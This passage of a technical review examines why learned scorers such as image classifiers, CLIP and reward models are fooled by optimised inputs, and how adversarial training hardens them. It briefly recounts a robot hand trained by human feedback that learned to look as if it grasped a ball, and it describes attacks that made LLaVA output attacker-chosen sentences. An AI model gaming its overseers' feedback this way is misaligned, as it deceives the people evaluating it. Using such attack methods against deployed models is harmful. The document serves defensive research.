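to the final gold score. At the best stopping point, this implies that ten rounds bring ten times the gain of one. That cannot continue indefinitely, and the authors expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved does not settle the matter, because it applies to comparisons chosen in advance and not to ones collected in response to exploits.

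The number of human labels needed for retraining depends on how widely each correction generalises. If one label makes the reward model reject a whole family of exploits, a few rounds of retraining may be enough. If every variant needs its own label, the reward model saves little human work. KataGo is a discouraging example, because it was still vulnerable to new versions of the same attack after nine rounds of attack and retraining. But those attackers could keep searching after the defence was finished, whereas a developer can stop training the generator as soon as its outputs are good. A reward model that fails against a determined attacker may therefore still be adequate for training.

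Retraining also relies on people recognising the exploit. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to look as if it were doing so. The people giving feedback approved of what they saw, so more feedback from the same view would have reinforced the behaviour.

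## Explanations that would apply to any kind of training

Neither false negatives nor the modality gap can explain why so many kinds of scorer fail. Researchers have proposed more general causes that involve patterns in the training data, how networks store what they learn, or inputs that training never covers. If any of these is right, switching between supervised and self-supervised training should affect which inputs fool a scorer more than whether such inputs exist.

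### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that small attacks work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. They call any function $f$ from images to numbers a feature. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

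$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A made-up example shows how such features can make a classifier both accurate and fragile. Suppose an image has 100 measurable properties, each equal to $0.2y$ plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the class $y$ is either 1 or $-1$. One property alone predicts the class correctly 58% of the time, but the sum of all 100 predicts it correctly 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts each property by 0.4 against the true class turns every $0.2y$ into $-0.2y$, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. Training for accuracy doesn't penalize a network for using these properties.

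To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that people would consider mislabelled. They took each training image, picked another class $t$, and changed the pixels slightly so that an ordinary classifier classified it as $t$. They then labelled the altered image $t$, so a picture that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

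| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet has fewer and broader classes than the full collection. The last row is the most convincing. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned only what people see would call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The trained network was instead more than four times as accurate as guessing on CIFAR-10. If the small changes had been quirks of the first classifier, learning them would not have helped with normal photographs.

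The team also built training sets by a different method. For each photograph $x$, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it to minimise

$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2,$$

where $x_r$ is the adjusted image and $g$ gives the values in a network's last hidden layer. The result received the label of $x$. When $g$ came from a network that had trained on attacked images, ordinary training on the new set produced a fairly robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that fragility comes at least partly from the data and that standard training doesn't make it inevitable.

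"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" does not claim that every adversarial example exploits patterns that help classify normal images. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and a network trained on those learned nothing that helped with normal images.

### The same test without labels

Ilyas and colleagues blamed supervised learning but tested no other kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three self-supervised methods: SimCLR; a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image; and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They used the matching method above, with $g$ taken from supervised networks, to build one set of images with robust features and one with non-robust features. After training on each set, they added a linear output layer and compared its accuracy with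 the same method's accuracy on ordinary images.

SimCLR kept 79% of its usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 with robust features. It kept 43% with non-robust features, and the worst method kept 31%. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, where a supervised network kept 65% with non-robust features while SimCLR and the diffusion model kept less than 15%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts useful for one kind of training.

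That comparison favoured supervised learning because the features came from a supervised network. An appendix reports the reverse test, which used non-robust features from each self-supervised network. Guessing would give 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | SimCLR | Masked autoencoder | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
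| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In every row, the method that supplied the features benefited most from them, though SimCLR nearly tied with the masked autoencoder in the second row. Self-supervised networks evidently have non-robust features too. Networks pick up different fragile patterns under different kinds of training, so these results indicate that the vulnerability is shared across paradigms and only its details are specific to each.

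The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define "useful" differently. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label, while Li and colleagues require it to support good representations under several kinds of training. A faint pattern that predicts "dog" can easily meet the first definition but not the second, since training without labels does little to reinforce it, and hiding patches or adding noise may destroy it. Neither study included CLIP, but its training captions name many of the same things as class labels, so it probably learns some of the same fragile patterns as a supervised classifier.

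Li and colleagues' results weaken the claim that the data alone explain why networks are vulnerable. They trained networks on robust features and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255, a stricter test than PGD. The supervised networks classified between 4% and 13% of the attacked test images correctly, depending on how much random flipping, cropping and colour change the training included. With another set of robust features, accuracy under attack was 3.5% for the supervised network, 2.7% for the masked autoencoder and 0.2% for SimCLR. Removing most of the fragile patterns from the training images was therefore not enough to make any of these networks robust, so some of the cause must lie in the networks or in how they learn.

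### More features than dimensions

One possible explanation is superposition, which occurs when a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is something the network represents, such as stripes or a wheel, as a direction in the layer's vector space. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores thousands of features, some must overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

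Write $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ for its strength. The layer holds the sum $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, and the network reads off feature $j$ as

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The second term is interference from the other features.

A two-dimensional example shows how an attacker can use it. Six features, A to F, are placed around a circle at intervals of 60°, and an input contains only A, at strength 1. The readout for A is 1, and the readout for its neighbour B is cos 60° = 0.5, so the attacker must close a gap of 0.5. Adding one unit of a feature changes B's readout minus A's by −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 1 for C, 0.5 for D, −0.5 for E and −1 for F. If the attacker changes all six strengths by 0.125, each in the direction that helps, the gains add up to 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, and a slightly larger change makes the network output B. At the point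 where the readouts are equal, A has a strength of 0.875 and B only 0.125. If each feature had its own dimension, only changes to A and B would affect the gap, and the attacker would have to change both by 0.5, so that the input contained as much of B as of A.

The sum resembles the one in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, but here overlaps between features determine which small changes add up.

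Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks trained to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. The overlaps alone were enough to calculate the best attack. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity with this predicted attack of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget tested.

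They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made the network classify a lorry as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", much as the overlaps between the class directions predicted. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified only 59% of unaltered images correctly. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

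Overlaps between classes explain the attacks well in networks with little representational space, but poorly in networks with more. Earlier layers may contain superposition that this test did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but say their experiments do not show that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features a network stored and the more an attack disturbed its output. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, so their arrangement matters as well as their number. Training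 the toy networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In one pair of networks the paper compares, average interference between features was half as large in the robust one.

Nobody can yet count the features in a real network, so as a proxy, Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately sparse autoencoders could rebuild the activity of layers in ResNet-18 classifiers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a few learned directions, which should be harder if the layer stores more features. With the same number of active directions, the rebuilt activity was more accurate for robust networks than for ordinary ones. In the last stage, PGD images also activated 351 directions on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Both results fit the theory, but robust training might simplify a layer's activity for other reasons, and an attack could activate more directions without exploiting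 their overlap. The decisive test would be to change superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis could not do.

This mechanism does not require labels. An ImageNet classifier like ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, and a contrastive network also has to fit many distinctions into a vector of limited length. CLIP's embedding may be more crowded than a classifier's, because it has to separate tens of thousands of captions per batch instead of a fixed list of classes. That would make CLIP more vulnerable to adversarial examples for a reason unrelated to self-supervision, but neither paper tested a contrastive model.

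### Directions the training data never fill

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a 150,528-dimensional space, but photographs vary along relatively few of those dimensions. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Training and testing on photographs therefore leave a scorer's behaviour unchecked in most directions.

In a simple case, training leaves part of a network's weights unchanged. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes $w\cdot x$ from its weights $w$ and the input $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $x$ multiplied by some number, so every update changes $w$ only by adding multiples of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a linear subspace, the part of $w$ perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. That part doesn't affect $w\cdot x$ for ordinary inputs, but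 it does when an attacker adds a change outside the subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, a 2023 paper, proves that small changes like this can fool such networks.

The loss affects only the number that multiplies $x$, so cross-entropy, a contrastive loss and a Bradley–Terry loss all leave the same directions untrained. This account therefore predicts vulnerability wherever the training targets come from. It is simplified, because real photographs do not lie in a flat subspace and weight decay gradually shrinks the weights in the untrained directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) lists related theories for curved data, including one in which the decision boundary stays close to the photographs and bends around them in shallow dimples.

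Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared supervised classifiers and CLIP directly. They wanted to know in how many directions the images that a network confidently assigns to a class can vary. To collect such images, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until a classifier gave the class a probability above 90%, or until CLIP's score for a text reached 0.6, about twice that of a typical photograph. They measured the spread of the results by the participation ratio,

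$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, $d$ equals $k$.

| Model and image size | Dimensions of image space | Images the model accepts | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
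| CLIP, CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Supervised ResNet-50, ImageNet size | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP and the supervised networks both accept images that vary in almost every direction, and nearly all of these images look like noise. For CLIP, the images varied in as many directions for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. The small differences between CLIP and the supervised networks mean little, because CLIP's threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the supervised networks' was a probability of 90%, which aren't directly comparable.

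Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the images that a network accepts as cats extend in nearly every direction, some of them must lie close to any picture of a dog. In a simplified model, the accepted images form a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

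where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. Each direction that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. At CIFAR-10's resolution, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

Measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers agree with the model. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy accepted images that varied in fewer directions and lay further from random noise. The images accepted by the most robust classifier, which had about 71% robust accuracy, still varied in around 250 dimensions. In the most robust networks, the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as deer with 80, yielded some images that people could recognise.

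The evidence for a causal link is weaker than it looks, because the dimension depends on how the team collected its images. Each search began from different noise and stopped at the threshold. If a tiny change is enough to reach the threshold, the final images vary almost as much as the noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension may then be another sign that accepted images lie close to any starting point, rather than the reason they do. The results from the 18 classifiers don't settle this, since robust training could change both the dimension and the distance without one causing the other.

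Untested directions are still the most natural explanation for fooling inputs such as the static that CLIP and AlexNet score too highly. This explanation extends easily to scorers that don't process images. Reward models are trained on readable answers, which doesn't teach them to score gibberish sensibly, and large rings of stones were rare in KataGo's ordinary self-play. Non-robust features better explain why a network trained on attacked photographs can learn anything about real ones. Both explanations may be true, and superposition may also contribute.

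### Attacks made on one kind of model and used on another

Li and colleagues found that attacks made on a self-supervised network mostly fail to fool a supervised one. If different kinds of training produced the same fragile patterns, these attacks should often succeed. Attacks transferred easily between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained with different methods (supervised learning, SimCLR, masked autoencoders and diffusion), even when the supervised and SimCLR networks had the same architecture.

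The attack's objective may partly explain why attacks have difficulty transferring between training paradigms. When Li and colleagues attacked with SimCLR's own loss, classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 33.2% when they just pushed each embedding away from its original position, without the random alterations, the extra network after the embeddings or the comparison with other images.

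Architecture also matters more than their test could show, because their three supervised networks were all convolutional. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made attacks on a supervised ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A basic iterative attack fooled that network 99.6% of the time, a convolutional VGG-16 36.5% and a vision transformer 7.5%, although all three were trained on labels. The choice of attack mattered as much. A method that averages gradients over nearby images fooled the same transformer 46.3% of the time. A low transfer rate between CLIP and a classifier is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training unless the architectures match and the attack is strong.

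The most detailed test of attacks made with CLIP is in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The attacks tried to make ImageNet classifiers label pictures of other things "hen", with changes of up to 32/255. The table gives the share of images for which each attack worked, for three existing attacks and the paper's own, UnivIntruder. The CLIP model was a vision transformer.

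| Attack | Made on | ResNet targets | Vision transformer targets | Average over seven architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | Supervised ResNet-50 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| Logit Margin | CLIP | 7.6% | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| FFT | Supervised ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 26.5% | 65.3% |
| FFT | CLIP | 9.1% | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| CGNC | Supervised ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 27.5% | 66.9% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 22.1% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
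| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 77.2% | 63.4% | 69.7% |

On average, the existing attacks transferred much worse from CLIP than from the supervised ResNet, as expected if training determines which patterns are fragile. But against vision transformers trained on labels, CLIP was about as good a starting point as the ResNet, and with CGNC it was more than twice as good. Similar architecture apparently made up for the difference in training, though Swin, another type of transformer, was harder to attack from CLIP. The comparison also mixes training method with training data, because the ResNet had learned from the same ImageNet photographs as its targets and CLIP had not.

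UnivIntruder shows that attacks can exceed those low rates. It searches for one pattern to add to every image. It adjusts the pattern until adding it shifts each image's CLIP embedding in the same direction as the shift from the text embedding of the image's real class to that of "hen". Random rotations, rescaling and blanked-out patches prevent the pattern from depending on details of one network. The attacker needs the names of the target's classes but no access to the target or its training images.

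People can usually see changes of 32/255, and a pattern that strong might contain something that really resembles a hen, so success on this scale does not prove that CLIP and the classifiers share a subtle flaw. On CIFAR-10, where the target class was "ship", success fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 71.1% at 16/255, a level at which nearly all of ten volunteers rated the images as normal. The 71.1% success rate still suggests that some of the shared weakness involves patterns people overlook.

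There is less evidence on attacks aimed at CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was more vulnerable than standard classifiers to transferred attacks on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) found that attacks made on CLIP models fooled other CLIP models more often when the attacker also used DINOv2, a network trained only on images. This suggests some overlap between contrastive training on captions and self-supervised training without captions. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites a finding that DINO's training makes classifiers no safer against adversarial examples than training on labels does.

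Even a perfect transfer rate would not show what causes a weakness. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. The first outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second replaces $\phi(x)$ with $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $w$ with $Q^{\mathsf T}w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, which cancels, so the output is the same. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally, but a change to the internal vector that fools one network usually does little to the other. Transfer of image attacks therefore shows that two networks respond similarly near those images, which could result from shared data, similar architecture or similar targets.

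Failed transfer, on the other hand, does not show that the target is safe or that its weakness has a different cause. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, superposition caused the vulnerability both when attacks usually transferred and when they rarely did. With uncorrelated inputs, networks that differed only in their random starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced the features into the same arrangement.

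## Training scoring models to resist optimised inputs

Fragile patterns and untested directions both come from what a scorer learns from. A direct remedy is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that fool the scorer while it is still learning and trains it on the correct output for each. The standard form comes from the 2017 paper in which Mądry and colleagues made PGD the usual test. Retraining KataGo on positions from finished attacks was a slower version of this, since adversarial training runs a new search against the current weights at every update.

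### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest losses that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label of image $x$, and $\delta$ for a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value. Each update has three steps:

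1. With the weights fixed, PGD takes a few steps on every image in the batch to find a $\delta$ that raises the loss.
2. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels.
3. It moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

Step 2 treats $\delta$ as a constant, although changing the weights would also change the worst $\delta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner search has found the true maximum, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient computed with $\delta$ held fixed at that maximum. PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the justification is also approximate. The search also slows training, because ten PGD steps add ten passes through the network to every update.

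Adding one clear property to the made-up images shows what this training does to a classifier. The images already have 100 weak properties, each equal to $0.2y$ plus noise. The clear property equals $1.5y$ plus the same kind of noise, and the attacker can shift every property by 0.4, as before.

| Training | Properties the best classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
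| Ordinary | All 101 | 99.4% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial | The clear one only | 93.3% | 86.4% |

The attack reverses every weak property but only shrinks the clear one from 1.5 to 1.1. Any weight on a weak property therefore makes the worst case worse, and adversarial training reduces that weight to zero. The second classifier loses six points of clean accuracy because it ignores properties that did predict the class. An attacker who can shift the clear property by 1.5 still reduces this classifier to guessing.

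### Image classifiers and their lost accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinarily trained ones. The last column of the table covers only models whose exact architecture had a published accuracy after ordinary training.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
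|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network with the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture first.) The ordinary ResNet-50 that Gupta and colleagues trained with labels kept 18.6% accuracy at an eighth of that budget. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but an attacker can still turn about a fifth of the leading model's correct answers into errors.

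The leading model also makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Part of that difference comes from architecture. But of the 184 models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary counterpart, exactly or approximately, only two were more accurate on unaltered images, both by less than half a percentage point. The loss of accuracy has shrunk over the years but has not disappeared.

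### Encoders trained without labels

While an encoder like SimCLR's is learning, there are no labels for an attack to contradict. RoCL and ACL, two methods from 2020, instead let the inner search maximise the contrastive loss itself:

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\,\|\delta_2\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{contrastive}}\big(\tau_1(x)+\delta_1,\ \tau_2(x)+\delta_2\big),$$

where $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$ are two randomly altered copies of the same image. The attack drives the copies' embeddings apart and towards those of other images, and the weight update pulls them back together.

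*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with supervised adversarial training and with the team's own method, AdvCL. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255. For the first three columns of results, the team froze each encoder and trained an output layer on clean, labelled images. For the last column, it fine-tuned the whole network on labelled, attacked images.

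| Adversarial training of the encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 79.8% | 44.4% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| RoCL | 79.9% | 39.5% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| ACL | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

With a frozen encoder, RoCL scored 14 points below supervised training under AutoAttack, ACL scored 3 points below it, and AdvCL matched it. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, where RoCL scored 8.7% and supervised training 19.5%. After adversarial fine-tuning, all three self-supervised methods scored higher than supervised training. By then every network had learned from labels and attacks together, so the fine-tuned results measure the value of the starting point.

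Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the robustness of the self-supervised encoders. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, than under PGD, by 2 points for the supervised network, 8 for AdvCL and 11 for RoCL. AdvCL seems clearly better than supervised training under PGD, but the two differ by only a third of a point under AutoAttack.

Most of AdvCL's gain came from attacking the full picture as well as randomly cropped and recoloured copies of it. RoCL and ACL attack only the copies, whereas a real attacker alters the full picture. When Fan and colleagues added the attacked full picture as a third view, accuracy under PGD reached 50.2%, compared with 42% to 44% for versions that attacked only the copies. AdvCL also groups the training images into clusters and trains the network to predict each image's cluster under attack. Without this step, accuracy under PGD was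 48.9% instead of 50.5%. The clusters came from another SimCLR encoder, so this step required no labels.

These results weaken the idea that contrastive training leaves an encoder with a weakness that only labels can remove. The early gap came largely from attacking the wrong version of the image. The evidence is limited to one small architecture and small photographs, however, and on CIFAR-10 the AdvCL encoder in the table had help from clusters made by an encoder that had seen ImageNet. (Clusters from an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 worked nearly as well.)

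### Hardening CLIP with class names or without

Training CLIP again from random weights would be costly, so TeCoA and FARE start from the finished model and adjust only its image encoder. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses labelled ImageNet photographs. It turns each class name into a text $t_k$ and applies a classifier's loss to the CLIP scores $s$:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_k)}}.$$

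Although the name stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, this is supervised adversarial training with CLIP's text embeddings as the output layer.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two drawbacks of the loss. It considers only the texts for ImageNet's classes, so training may distort an image's scores for every other text. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, so the embedding's length can drift. This drift matters for chatbots that use CLIP's encoder to process images, because they take in the embedding at its original length.

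Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. With $f_0$ as the original image encoder, which stays fixed, and $f$ as the copy in training, it minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The attack moves the embedding as far as it can from where the original model put the unaltered image, and training brings it back. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that staying close in this sense also preserves CLIP scores:

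$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}$$

for any text $t$ with embedding $g(t)$. The same inequality holds if $f(x+\delta)$ replaces $f(x)$. If every allowed attack leaves the embedding within a distance $\eta$ of the original, no text's score can change by more than $2\eta/\|f_0(x)\|_2$. The protection therefore covers texts that were never part of the training. On new images, though, nothing guarantees that $\eta$ will be small.

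The team trained both methods on ImageNet for two passes, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table gives accuracy under the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, first on ImageNet and then averaged over 13 other datasets.

| Image encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% / 73.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
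| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% / 60.0% | 62.3% / 43.6% | 37.3% / 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% / 67.0% | 46.1% / 43.1% | 16.6% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% / 54.2% | 60.6% / 42.3% | 44.3% / 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% / 61.1% | 52.4% / 45.9% | 33.3% / 32.4% |

On ImageNet, TeCoA is well ahead, as expected of a method trained on ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy at the same training budget. The difference is largest for fine distinctions such as car models, where training at 4/255 reduced clean accuracy from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA and to 63.8% with FARE. Both methods made the classification of satellite images much less accurate.

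The two methods are about equally robust on the other collections when trained and attacked at 4/255. FARE leads by half a point only because of PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which it scores 50%, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both average 31%. A label-free objective can therefore make CLIP about as robust as a supervised one, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, except on the data whose labels the supervised method used.

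Hardening the encoder also protects larger systems built on it, such as the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six sentences of their choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks, by altering 25 photographs for each sentence. At an attack budget of 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the encoders trained at that budget, even after 10,000 attack steps. The language model needed no retraining. The team attacked LLaVA's captions and answers, so it is still unclear how much a hardened encoder would protect the scores LLaVA gives when it judges images.

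### The text encoder

FARE leaves the text side of CLIP as it was, and an attacker may be able to alter the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, extended the loss to texts with a method called LEAF. With $g_0$ as the original text encoder, it minimises

$$\max_{t'\in\mathcal N_k(t)}\ \|g(t')-g_0(t)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal N_k(t)$ contains the texts that differ from $t$ by at most $k$ inserted, deleted or replaced characters. PGD does not work on characters, so LEAF tests 50 random positions by putting a space in each, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there.

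A single typing error can change a caption's meaning, for example by turning one word into another, which makes the original embedding the wrong target. LEAF therefore rejects changes that create a new English word. Training without this rule reduced the model's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%, but with the rule the drop was small.

In a test of sorting news items by topic, LEAF raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random typing errors alone, without searching for attacks, added 9.9 points, about half of this gain. LEAF trained only on one-character changes, but it still outperformed the untreated text encoder under attacks of up to five characters. A model needed both a hardened image encoder and a hardened text encoder to withstand attacks on both images and texts.

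### Hardened encoders and human judgement

FARE needs only an image encoder, so it also works on models that have never processed text. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Francesco Croce and colleagues applied it to CLIP and to the self-supervised encoder DINO, then used the cosine between two image embeddings to score how similar the images were. Such scorers can be tested on NIGHTS, a collection of image triplets in which people have judged which of two images is more like the third. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and an attack that alters the third image can push a scorer's accuracy well below that.

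| Encoder, all ViT-B/16 | Clean | At most 4/255 per pixel | Total length at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 91.9% | 79.4% | 77.1% |

Hardening brought both encoders closer to human judgement on unaltered images, though DINO had little room to improve. On BAPPS, a second collection made of small distorted image patches, agreement with people rose from 71.5% to 74.4% for DINO and from 68.3% to 74.1% for CLIP. This reverses the usual trade-off, in which hardening worsens performance on unaltered images. Croce's team suggests that the training suppresses faint patterns people cannot see, so the scorer relies on shapes and objects, as people do.

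DINO learned from images alone and CLIP from captioned images, but with the same architecture and the same hardening, they were almost equally robust to the attack they had trained on. CLIP did worse than DINO under the limit on total length, which training had not covered. The attacks were much more successful on BAPPS, where they reduced the hardened DINO to 23.7% and the hardened CLIP to 19.3% at 4/255, and to 18.2% and 8.7% under the limit on total length. Part of the difference between the two encoders may come from their training data.

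The same experiments also bear on fooling inputs. Croce's team started from a noisy grey image and followed the gradient to raise the CLIP score for a text, without using an image generator or altered copies of the image. Ordinary CLIP mostly gave noise. Hardened CLIP gave pictures with recognisable features of what the text described, including well-known paintings and public figures. When the target was another image's embedding, the hardened encoder recovered the original's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small lettering.

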